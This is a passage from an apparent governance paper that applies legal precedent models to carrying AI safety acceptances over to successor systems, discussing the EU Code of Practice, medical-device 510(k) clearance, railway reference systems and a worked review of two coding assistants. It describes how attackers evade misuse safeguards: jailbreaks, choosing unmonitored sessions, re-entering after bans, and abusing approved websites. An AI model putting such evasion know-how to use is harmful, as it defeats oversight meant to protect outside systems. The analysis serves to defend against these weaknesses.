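Measurement error is harder to deal with. Suppose the accepted model got 94 per cent of 500 dosing questions right, and the successor got 95 per cent of a different 500. The successor scores higher on this dimension, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so it could easily be the less accurate of the two. The result model doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it considers only whether one value is at least as good as the other.

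The reviewer can give both models the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. She can also require the successor to do better by more than the likely error, or ask for more questions. If she still can't tell which model is better, she should record a relevant difference.

### What if the list leaves something out?

The objection that the legal models presuppose relevance matters for safety here, because an unlisted feature can raise the risk without counting as a relevant difference. This is more likely with AI systems than with most machines. According to Lee and colleagues, developers discover many capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and some weaknesses appear only in tests that resemble real use. One such weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in the text it reads.

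The list also depends on which harms people want to prevent. Feakins and colleagues discuss a definition of catastrophic harm that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A list based on that definition could omit a model's tendency to flatter its users, even though flattery can reinforce bias or cause psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which hazards count. In the hospital's case, a developer who sells the model should not decide alone.

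No repair can guarantee a complete list, but the reviewer can ask for a record of everything that changed and treat each change as relevant until someone explains why it doesn't affect the risk. She should also have someone who doesn't work for the developer look for behaviour that appears in neither file.

This will often stop an acceptance from carrying over. Retraining changes a model in ways nobody can list, so a retrained successor would need new behavioural tests even if its description were unchanged. Those tests are expensive, but a change of colour scheme or a faster server could still be approved quickly.

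### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Even with a complete and accurate list, adding a safeguard can make a system less safe. Suppose a hospital model keeps logs of its conversations. Encrypting the logs protects patients' details if someone steals them. Monitoring software searches the logs for dangerous answers and alerts staff. These invented figures give the chance of a serious incident in a year:

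| Safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| encrypted logs | 3% |
| log monitoring | 2% |
| both | 3% |

The monitoring software can't read encrypted logs. A system with both safeguards is therefore only as safe as one with encryption alone.

Suppose the hospital tolerates a risk of up to 2.5 per cent and has accepted a system with log monitoring, which has a risk of 2 per cent. The developer then adds encryption, and the risk rises to 3 per cent. The new system has every safeguard the old one had and one more, so there is no relevant difference and the result model requires the hospital to accept it, even though the risk is now above the limit.

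Each safeguard is assigned to the correct side, since it lowers the risk when used alone. Of the four ways to add a single safeguard in the table, only adding encryption to monitoring raises the risk, so testing each safeguard separately would miss the problem.

The reviewer, unlike a defendant arguing against a precedent, needs to look at the favourable differences, because one of them causes the harm in this example.

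The same thing can happen with a dimension. Suppose the accepted model gets 6 per cent of its answers wrong, and the pharmacist catches nine in ten of those. Out of every 1,000 answers, 60 are wrong and 6 get past the pharmacist. The successor gets 3 per cent wrong. Because the pharmacist now rarely finds a mistake, he reads less carefully and catches seven in ten. Of the 30 wrong answers, 9 get past him, so more errors reach patients even though the model has improved and he still reads every answer.

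One fix is to describe the features more precisely. If the list replaces "log monitoring" with "monitoring that can read the logs", the new system lacks a safety-favouring feature and the precedent no longer binds. The list could also record the share of wrong answers that the pharmacist catches, not just that he reads them all. But someone must first notice that the safeguards conflict. Ten safeguards form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and no reviewer will check them all.

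A better repair requires only that risk be no higher for the new system than for the precedent system, not that risk be monotone in general. The reviewer can list the favourable differences alongside the unfavourable ones and ask whether each could weaken a safeguard the precedent system relied on. Then she can test the whole system with all its safeguards running. If the two systems' lists of features are identical, she doesn't need monotone risk, because a complete list guarantees that the risks are equal. The amount of work depends mostly on how much has changed.

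### The same system in different circumstances

A system can become riskier without changing. Lee and colleagues stress that prompts, connected tools and users' working habits strongly shape what a model does, so a reviewer can't assess the model in isolation. A dosing model that is safe on a ward with experienced nurses may not be safe for patients at home. Attackers may also have found a way around a filter that stopped them last year.

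Wider use also raises the total risk. If ten hospitals use the system and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious incident per year, the chance of at least one incident among them in a year is about 18 per cent. A national regulator may find that unacceptable even if each hospital was right to accept its own risk.

The limit on acceptable risk can also change. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends partly on which safeguards are available and what they cost. Suppose the hospital accepted the first model without software to block extreme doses because such software would have taken years to build. If that software is now cheap,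 a successor without it may fail the ALARP test, even though it is as safe as the first model.

The reviewer can account for all these changes by asking whether she would accept the *precedent system* today, for the new use and against current threats. If she wouldn't, its old acceptance can't support the successor. An expiry date on each acceptance would ensure that a reviewer asks this question.

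### Why the reason model is riskier for safety

Under the reason model, $c_1$ can bind even if the new plaintiff took no security measures. That makes sense in law, because the court has the authority to rule that deception is enough to outweigh the defendant's factors.

Suppose the hospital accepted a dosing model with a high test score, and used it with log monitoring, software that blocked extreme doses and a pharmacist who read every answer. The reviewer gave only the test score as her reason. A successor has the same score and no new hazards, but nobody reads its answers. Under the result model, the missing pharmacist is a relevant difference, so the precedent doesn't bind her. Under the reason model, she must accept the successor.

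The new system could lack any or all of the three safeguards that the reason left out. These safeguards can be present or absent in $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and the reviewer examined only the one with all three present. The derivation fails for the other seven because the new system is then weaker in a way that affects the risk.

We can restore it with a stronger premise about the precedent. Let $R$ be the safety-favouring features named in the reason, and $H$ the risk-favouring features of the precedent system. The reviewer would need to know that

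$$\rho(R \cup H) \leq \tau$$

This inequality means that a system with all the known hazards and only the safeguards named in the reason would still be acceptable. If the inequality holds, risk is monotone, and the other premises are true, then every system that the reason model requires the reviewer to accept is acceptable. But the hospital has probably never tested such a stripped-down system, and the reviewer can't make the inequality true by writing a short reason.

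She should be equally cautious about recording that a lower test score would have been enough. She needs evidence about how many wrong doses would reach patients at that score. Without it, she should name every safeguard the safety case relied on, at its actual level, and so return to the result model.

The reason model is safer for questions the hospital has the authority to decide. For example, the board may rule that faster answers don't justify sending patients' names to an outside company. Later reviewers can treat that ranking of privacy over speed as binding until a case raises a consideration the board didn't weigh. They don't need to test whether the ranking is true, because it states the hospital's priorities.

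### When no precedent settles the question

When no precedent forces a court's decision, the court may decide for either side, and its decision helps fill a gap in the law.

For the reviewer, an unforced case means only that the earlier acceptances don't show whether the new system's risk is within the limit. Her choice doesn't change that risk. If she treated the lack of a binding precedent as freedom to accept, she would be approving the system because she knew too little about it. She should assess it fully, and the hospital shouldn't use it in the meantime.

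A full assessment can still use the precedent system as an analogy, in Schauer's sense of an earlier case that helps with the present decision. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, in which organisations track the hazards they must control. The precedent system's log is a good place to start looking for hazards in the new system, as long as the reviewer also looks for hazards the log doesn't list.

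### Past refusals

The result model treats both sides alike, so a refusal can also bind. Suppose the hospital refused a system because its risk was above the limit. If a new system has no safety-favouring feature that the refused one lacked, and has every risk-favouring feature of the refused one, the argument runs in reverse:

$$r(N) \geq r(P) > \tau$$

The other premises stay the same, except that the refused system must really have been too risky. Reviewers often refuse a system only because the developer hasn't shown it to be safe. Such a refusal doesn't establish that $r(P) > \tau$, so it can't show that a later system is dangerous. But if the next developer offers no better evidence, the reviewer should refuse again for the same reason. The file therefore needs to record whether the reviewer found the system too risky or the evidence too weak.

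A developer can escape a binding refusal by pointing to an added safeguard or a hazard that is no longer present, but the system must still pass a full assessment before it is accepted.

Refusals also depend on monotone risk. Suppose the hospital refused the system with both encryption and monitoring because its 3 per cent risk was above the 2.5 per cent limit. The developer then removes the encryption, and the risk falls to 2 per cent. The refusal still binds because the new system has fewer safeguards, even though its risk is now below the limit.

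A wrong refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrong acceptance. The developer has good reason to contest a refusal and show that the monitoring now works, whereas a wrong acceptance may go unchallenged until a patient is harmed. A wrong refusal still does harm if it keeps staff on a more dangerous system. A reviewer can reasonably let refusals bind on weaker evidence than acceptances, provided that developers can always ask for a full assessment.

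Keeping refusals on file also helps reveal conflicts between safeguards. Suppose the hospital accepted a system with monitoring and refused one with both monitoring and encryption. The acceptance would require it to accept the second system too, which contradicts the refusal. A court would resolve the contradiction by the rank and date of the decisions. The reviewer should instead find out why the system with more safeguards did worse. In this case, she would find that the monitoring software can't read the encrypted logs.

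## Existing rules that compare a new system with an accepted one

The European Union already lets developers of advanced AI models and railway systems rely on an earlier acceptance, and the United States does the same for medical devices. The AI rules are the newest and the closest to the hospital's problem.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls *systemic risk*. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose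 AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and the other experts who led the drafting of that chapter, states that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has to identify its systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. The assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The signatory then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

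Appendix 2 of the chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and explains its purpose with the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it has little extra to do for the other two as long as they have similar safeguards. This is an a fortiori argument, since the smaller models should be able to do less harm behind similar safeguards.

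The full conditions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. A model can be a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider put it on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, the provider took it through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
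2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Providers automatically meet this condition for their own models. For anyone else's model, they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model can then count as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

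1. After looking for ways in which the risk could lead to harm, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any relevant benchmark. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. There are also no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

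The provider must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the reference model, the benchmark scores and the known differences.

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the legal models or in the premises for carrying an acceptance over:

| Condition in the Code | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Full assessment of the reference model | sound precedent |
| Enough knowledge of the reference model | accurate descriptions |
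| No materially different scenario | complete list of factors |
| No higher score on any benchmark | result model with dimensions |
| No known difference that could materially raise the risk | no relevant differences ($D$ is empty) |
| Safety margin | none, because the legal models treat every value as exact |

A provider makes the comparison separately for each risk. A new model might be similarly safe on biological weapons but need a full assessment for cyberattacks. This resembles IBP's issue-by-issue comparison. Each comparison also covers a single version of each model, so a provider that changes the model behind a product can't rely on an earlier comparison just because the product's name is the same.

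### Comparing benchmark scores

Let $b_i(P)$ be the reference model's score on benchmark $i$ and $b_i(N)$ the new model's. Without any margins, the second condition is

$$b_i(N) \leq b_i(P) \quad \text{for every benchmark } i$$

This is the result model with dimensions. Under the Code, high scores count against the new model, because a more capable model could do more harm. High scores on the hospital's dosing tests count in its favor, since a model that gives more accurate doses is safer. Even under the Code, a less capable model isn't always safer, because the Code lists unreliability as a possible source of risk and a weaker model may well be less reliable.

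The condition covers every relevant benchmark, so a provider can't offset a higher score on one with a lower score on another. Consider these invented scores:

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 71 | 66 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 40 | 42 |
| Virology | 55 | 48 |

The new model's average is lower, and it passes the benchmark test for biological risk, where the relevant benchmarks are general reasoning and virology. But for cyberattacks, the result model would treat the rise from 40 to 42 as a relevant difference, so the earlier acceptance wouldn't bind.

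The Code is more lenient, because it lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Some tolerance is sensible, since otherwise a rise of half a point could lead to weeks of extra testing. But to use the exception, the provider has to judge how much two points on the benchmark add to the risk of a cyberattack, and the benchmark comparison was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

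If each model attempted a different set of 200 vulnerability tasks, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the new model could also be ten points better. If "within a negligible margin of error" covered any gap that chance could explain, a provider could make a larger increase acceptable just by using a smaller benchmark.

The safety margin should prevent this. One way to apply it is to require

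$$b_i(N) + m_i \leq b_i(P)$$

where $m_i$ is larger when the scores are less certain. A much weaker sibling of the reference model would still pass easily, while a near-twin would need more precise tests. The Code does not prescribe this formula or give a figure for the margin, so two careful providers could reach different answers from the same scores.

The reference model's score can change too, because better prompts and tools often improve an old model's results. Suppose a provider accepted a model that scored 40, then raised its score to 50 with new tools. A new model that scores 48 would pass a comparison with the updated score, but nobody has accepted the risk of a model that scores 48 or 50. The provider should either compare the new model with the original score of 40 or first decide whether the old model is still acceptable at 50. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with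 the same uncertainty by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### What the benchmarks don't cover

Even exact scores would cover only part of the risk, because the benchmark condition covers only capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that the Code distinguishes capabilities from propensities and from *affordances*, which arise from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users. The Code's examples of affordances and related sources of risk include access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

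The third condition lists differences in capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but not in affordances. Its closing reference to "other reasonable grounds" covers differences in affordances, and the search for new scenarios may reveal them. Still, a provider who checks only the listed items could miss an important change.

This is a particular problem for the small models that the clause is meant to help. Suppose the smaller of two siblings scores lower on every benchmark but costs a twentieth as much to run. An attacker can then make 20 times as many attempts for the same money. If the larger model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and the smaller one in 1 per cent, 100 attempts with the larger model would produce about two successes, while 2,000 attempts with the smaller one would produce about 20. A provider that has considered cost should treat this as a reasonable ground to believe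 that the smaller model poses a higher risk, despite its lower benchmark scores.

### Known and material differences

Unlike the result model, the Code's third condition counts only differences that the provider knows about and that could foreseeably cause a *material* increase in risk. Both limits make it easier for a comparison to succeed. Deciding whether an increase is material requires the weighing that the result model avoids, and a provider who looks less carefully will know of fewer differences that count against the comparison.

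The first condition partly makes up for this, because the provider has to search for risk scenarios before making the comparison. In that search, the provider must take account of incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant from the AI Office. The legal models have no equivalent step. But a scenario that nobody thought of can still be missed under both conditions.

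The Code is stricter than the result model in one respect. The result model ignores added safeguards, but under the Code any known difference in safeguards counts if it could materially raise the risk. A provider who knew that encrypting its logs would prevent its monitoring software from reading them couldn't treat the encryption as harmless just because it is a safeguard.

### Models from before the Code

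The Code also departs from the premise that the precedent is sound, because a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model without a full assessment. When the chapter came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models available. Their developers could use them as references unless there were reasonable grounds to believe that the models' risks were unacceptable.

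A comparison with such a model, like the "no worse than baseline" claims described earlier, can't show that either model is acceptable. There is a practical case for the exception. Without it, providers would have had no reference models when the Code began, and the older models had at least some track record. The exception should also matter less over time, because a new flagship that outscores all the older models can't rely on them, although a small model released years later might.

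### What a provider gains from the status

The new model's status reduces the provider's work in several ways:

- It doesn't need independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it doesn't have to give such evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its recorded reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model has the status for every systemic risk the provider has identified.
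- According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

The provider must still explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions, and it must still report serious incidents.

External evaluation is probably the most important of these. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving outside evaluators more access makes them less likely to miss or overestimate dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators are therefore well placed to find a difference that the provider doesn't know about. But under Appendix 2, once the provider decides that it knows of no important difference, it no longer needs the evaluators. If the provider is wrong, perhaps nobody outside the company will test the model closely enough to find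 out.

In practice the loss may be smaller, because the same paper says that companies typically give external evaluators limited access, information and time. It also says that wider access could strain the companies' own staff. Exempting a clearly weaker sibling could leave evaluators more time for the flagship, which seems worthwhile. An exemption is less worthwhile when two models have nearly the same scores, because a small undetected difference could reverse the result.

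Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how providers use the clause. The justification goes to the AI Office, and the provider may not have to publish even a summary. In court, the other side can read the precedent and point out how the new case differs. Here only the AI Office can do that, so it needs enough experts to check whether a "minor" increase was minor. The chapter's chairs supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had drafted the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold for computing power.

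### A separate comparison for security

The Code contains a second comparison, with a different justification. Providers normally have to protect a model's parameters against theft. They are exempt if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, and nobody needs to have accepted it. The comparison concerns only how much extra risk a theft would create, so it can't show that the provider's model is safe enough to release. Each stronger downloadable model also lets more models qualify for the exemption, without any new decision by the AI Office.

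### When a reference model loses its standing

If a reference model stops meeting the conditions, the provider has six months to find another safe reference model for each model that relied on it, or to complete every part of that model's assessment that it had skipped or reduced. The provider therefore has to reopen its earlier acceptance of those models, whereas a court that overrules a precedent doesn't have to reopen the cases that relied on it.

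Suppose a company fully assesses a large model in January and uses it as the reference for a smaller one. In June, the company discovers that it underestimated the large model's ability to write malicious software, so the large model no longer qualifies as a reference. The company has until December to find another reference for the smaller model or finish assessing the smaller model.

The company must act sooner if the discovery also gives it reason to doubt that the smaller model's risks are acceptable. In that case, it has to update its report on that model within a reasonable time. If it then finds that the risks aren't acceptable, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. Serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" can trigger the same review, and the Code's definition of similar models includes reference models and the models compared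 with them.

The six-month limit therefore mostly matters when the reference model's problem doesn't obviously affect the smaller one. Even so, six months seems generous. It is about 130 business days, and the Code suggests 20 are enough for most evaluations, although finding qualified evaluators also takes time. The option to choose another reference follows the logic of the result model, in which one binding precedent is enough. But a reviewer should ask why the first reference failed before accepting a second, since both may have the same fault.

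### Can one comparison rest on another?

Suppose a provider compares model $N_1$ with a fully assessed model $P$, then $N_2$ with $N_1$, and so on. If each model really is no riskier than the one before, the last is no riskier than $P$, however long the chain. With a tolerance, this guarantee fails. If each step can add up to $\epsilon$ to the risk, then after $k$ steps we know only that

$$r(N_k) \leq r(P) + k\epsilon$$

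For example, five successive two-point increases would raise a score for finding vulnerabilities from 40 to 50, even if each increase looked minor.

The Code appears to prevent such chains. Unless a reference model predates the Code, the provider must have completed the full assessment for it. The six-month rule refers to completing the parts that a provider previously skipped, which implies that a model accepted by comparison hasn't had the full assessment. On this reading, every new model must be compared directly with a fully assessed or pre-Code model, so the tolerance applies only once. A provider could argue that an assessment still counts as complete if it used exemptions the Code allows. The AI Office would do well to reject that argument explicitly.

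### How developers word the comparison

The research organisation METR has written a model framework that companies can adapt to the Code. The August version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), largely repeats the conditions of Appendix 2, but adds that differences in architecture and deployment can also rule out a comparison. This fills most of the gap left by affordances. METR also warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

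By November 2025, METR had changed several details:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests to confirm that the model stays within known limits | listed among the streamlined processes a company may use | the company will still run them |
| Public information about the risks covered by the comparison | no reduction listed | the company may reduce it |
| The new model stops qualifying although its reference still does | not covered | the full framework applies |

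The first and third changes make the template stricter. The second follows the Code but makes the comparison harder for outsiders to examine. METR says that the template isn't what it would recommend if there were no regulation, and that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copies the wording therefore shouldn't present it as endorsed by METR.

OpenAI's framework bases acceptance on fixed risk tiers. The company tests whether a model has reached a tier and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Unlike a baseline set by an earlier model, the tiers don't shift as the company releases more models.

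Some tiers still contain a comparison. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical threats applies when a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Its first tier for cyberattacks covers help equivalent to publicly available resources. The 2021 baseline is fixed, but public resources keep improving, so the cyberattack tier can cover a more capable model each year.

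Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses Risk Reports to assess the overall risk and whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify it. An earlier version of the policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo one. One test was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Another was six months' accumulated work on fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its system card stated that the model met neither test when compared with Claude Opus 4.

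Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small increases could not add up unnoticed across a series of models. But the rule allowed a fourfold increase, which is large compared with the "minor" one the Code allows. Meeting the rule also showed only that a new model was not yet due for a full assessment, which is a weaker claim than that it was as safe as the old one.

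### Medical devices and their predicates

In the United States, the makers of many medical devices can sell a new one after showing that it is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 513(i) of the Act contains the test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or else meet two further conditions:

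- The maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one.
- The device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from the predicate.

This test sorts differences more usefully than the result model does. A new intended use ends the comparison, and so does a technological change that raises a different question. Other technological differences require evidence. Suppose a company changes the metal in a hip implant. The new implant may wear faster, but wear was already a concern with the predicate, so the company can measure it. If the new implant also releases a drug, the company can't use the predicate to judge the dose.

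The hospital's reviewer could make the same distinction. Retraining the dosing model raises a familiar question, whether the doses are correct, and the reviewer can answer it with new tests. Letting the model place orders is a new use, and it raises questions that nobody had to ask when the model only gave advice.

The weakness of 510(k) is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and that one by comparison with another. These chains can go back to devices that were on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress introduced the present system. Like AI models from before July 2025, those devices could serve as references without a full assessment. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process dealt with equivalence, not safety. It noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, spent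 an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full review of a high-risk device.

The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two devices worldwide.

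The FDA clears thousands of devices a year this way, so one failure doesn't show how often the route goes wrong. The long chain may not have been the main cause either, since a good clinical trial of the final implant might have revealed the problem regardless of which earlier devices it was compared with. But the chain made it easy to mistake a long series of comparisons for repeated findings of safety.

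In 2014 guidance, the FDA rejected "split predicates", where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. This matches the result model's rule that a single precedent has to pass the whole test. The law also excludes predicates that the FDA has removed from the market. A device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still qualify, although draft FDA guidance from 2023 recommends choosing predicates without design-related recalls. If a predicate loses its standing, the devices that relied on it keep their clearance, and the Code's six-month rule is stronger on this point.

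### Reference systems on the railways

European railways use a stricter form of comparison. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company that plans a significant change to the railway first identifies the hazards. It can then show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body assesses the work.

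A reference system has to meet four conditions:

1. Experience in use has already shown that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the company is making the change.
2. Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
3. It operates under similar conditions.
4. It is used in a similar environment.

The first condition covers two of the premises for carrying an acceptance over, that the precedent is sound and that the standard has not changed. The other conditions include the system's surroundings, which the Code's list of known differences leaves out. For example, a level-crossing barrier that has worked well on a quiet rural line may not be a suitable reference for one beside a busy school.

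If the new system matches the reference, the company can accept the risks from hazards that the reference covers. It can also take safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or record. If the new system deviates, the company must show that the system is at least as safe as the reference, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must find additional safety measures for the deviations.

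The company therefore doesn't have to start again because of a difference, but it needs an argument to dismiss the difference as minor. Suppose a new barrier matches the old one except that it closes faster. The company can keep the earlier findings on hazards such as power failures, but it has to assess whether the faster barrier might trap a car. This resembles distinguishing a precedent on one issue while following it on the others. It works only if the company can tell which hazards the difference affects, which is usually easier with a barrier than with a retrained AI model.

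Evidence from use is also harder to gather for AI. A barrier may operate for decades before an engineer chooses it as a reference, but developers often replace an AI model within a year. That may be too soon for rare harms to appear, and the users who would have discovered them move to the new model.

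## A worked review of a new system against a precedent

This section follows a single example, whose details and figures are invented. A company sells Coder 1, an AI assistant that writes programs and runs them. Last year, reviewers fully assessed the risk that people with little hacking experience would use Coder 1 for a cyberattack, and they accepted that risk. The company now wants to replace it with Coder 2, which is faster and better at ordinary programming. It asks two reviewers, Priya and Tom, to carry the acceptance over to Coder 2.

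### Listing the differences

Priya and Tom start with the features in Coder 1's file and add everything the company has changed. Many of the safeguards are realistic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant with refusal training, identity checks, monitoring and account bans.

| Feature | Favours acceptance when | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Relevant difference? |
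|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | lower | 40% | 29% | no |
| Harmful requests refused under attack | higher | 90% | 96% | no |
| Sessions monitored | higher | 100% | 85% | **yes** |
| Identity check for new users | present | yes | no | **yes** |
| Payment-card check for new users | present | no | yes | no |
| Account bans | present | yes | yes | no |
| Runs the programs it writes | absent | yes | yes | no |
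| Internet access for those programs | absent | no | yes | **yes** |
| List of approved websites | present | no | yes | no |
| Memory of earlier sessions | disputed | no | yes | disputed |

Testers measure refusals with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The company monitors fewer Coder 2 sessions because it now offers private sessions to business customers.

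Leaving memory aside, the set of relevant differences is

$$D = \{\text{monitoring},\ \text{identity check},\ \text{internet access}\}$$

The company could truthfully describe Coder 2 as a model with better test results and two new safeguards, but these improvements don't remove any entries from $D$.

### Trying to play the differences down

The reviewers next ask whether anything makes up for each difference, using CATO's two moves, substitution and cancellation. For this they need a small factor hierarchy:

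| Concern | Features that help | Features that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting harmful help | few hacking tasks solved, refusals | |
| Stopping attackers early | monitoring, account bans | |
| Keeping banned users out | identity check, card check | |
| Protecting outside systems | approved websites | running programs, internet access |

The company argues that the list of approved websites offsets the risk of internet access, because programs can reach only the sites that programmers need. It has to show that attackers can't get around the list. Its testers tried to connect to other sites and failed, but they didn't try to misuse the approved ones. Public code libraries accept uploads from strangers, so an attacker could use one to pass commands to a victim's computer. The company also measured the 29 per cent score with internet access switched off, so it would have to repeat that test with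 access switched on. The company instead decides to launch Coder 2 without internet access, which removes the difference.

The company offers the card check as a substitute for the identity check, since both make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. The reviewers need to know whether the card check works as well. Clymer and colleagues describe a suitable test. In the main evaluation, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores instead. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity check.

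Priya and Tom ask for the same test of the card check. It shows that a banned user needs about 10 hours to get back into Coder 1 but only 2 hours to get back into Coder 2. With either assistant, a tester who wants useful answers to 20 harmful requests would get banned about five times along the way:

| | Time spent on jailbreaks | Time lost to five bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 30 hours | 50 hours | 80 hours |
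| Coder 2 | 50 hours | 10 hours | 60 hours |

Coder 2's better refusals add 20 hours, but its weaker check saves an attacker 40. The substitution fails.

The total hours an attacker needs is also a better feature to compare than its parts, and can replace refusals, bans and both checks. Bench-Capon suggests a similar step for the tax cases, where a shorter stay abroad might require a higher share of foreign income. He would replace the two features with one factor, whether the income is sufficient *given* the absence. If Coder 2's total had been 90 hours, the missing identity check would not have been a relevant difference, and nobody would have had to guess how many refusals an identity check is worth. But the total is only reliable if the testers work as real attackers would, and real attackers may need far less time if they share jailbreaks online.

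The remaining issue is monitoring, which fell from 100 to 85 per cent. This matters more than the size of the fall suggests, because attackers can choose the unmonitored sessions. The company suggests that account bans can substitute for monitoring because both stop attackers early. But Coder 1 already had bans, and the company bans only accounts that its monitoring has flagged. The reviewers find no substitute for the lost monitoring, because an attacker in a private session would lose no time to bans and would need only 50 hours.

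### A disagreement about memory

Priya thinks memory favours acceptance. Attackers often split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, and an assistant that remembers the earlier ones is more likely to notice the pattern. Tom thinks memory counts against acceptance, because a beginner can return to a half-finished attack without explaining it again.

Priya and Tom agree on every other entry in the table and that memory affects how much harmful help the assistant gives, but they disagree about which side it favours. If Priya is right, memory is a safeguard that Coder 1 lacked and so isn't a relevant difference, but if Tom is right, it belongs in $D$.

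This dispute is much narrower than whether Coder 2 is "similar enough", and the company could test it by giving testers the same projects with memory on and off. Memory might still turn out to expose split-up requests but speed up long projects, and Priya and Tom would then have to decide which kind of attack matters more. The definition of $D$ wouldn't help them decide, because they need to assign memory a direction before they can use the definition to determine whether memory is a relevant difference.

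### Where the result and reason models part

Last year's reviewers wrote down only two reasons for accepting Coder 1: it solved no more than 40 per cent of the hacking tasks and refused at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. Coder 2 meets both limits when its internet access is off. Priya and Tom treat the two limits as factors and apply both models to three versions of Coder 2:

| Version of Coder 2 | Result model | Reason model |
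|---|---|---|
| As submitted | open | open |
| Internet access off | open | Priya: must accept; Tom: open |
| Internet access and memory off | open | must accept |

Under both models, last year's decision doesn't settle whether to approve the submitted version, because internet access is a new risk. When the company switches internet access off, the system still lacks two safeguards, full monitoring and the identity check. Under the result model, their absence is enough to keep the decision open. Under the reason model, it doesn't matter, because last year's reviewers didn't name either safeguard in their reasons. Only a new risk could then justify a different decision, so the answer depends on the dispute over whether the system's memory is one.

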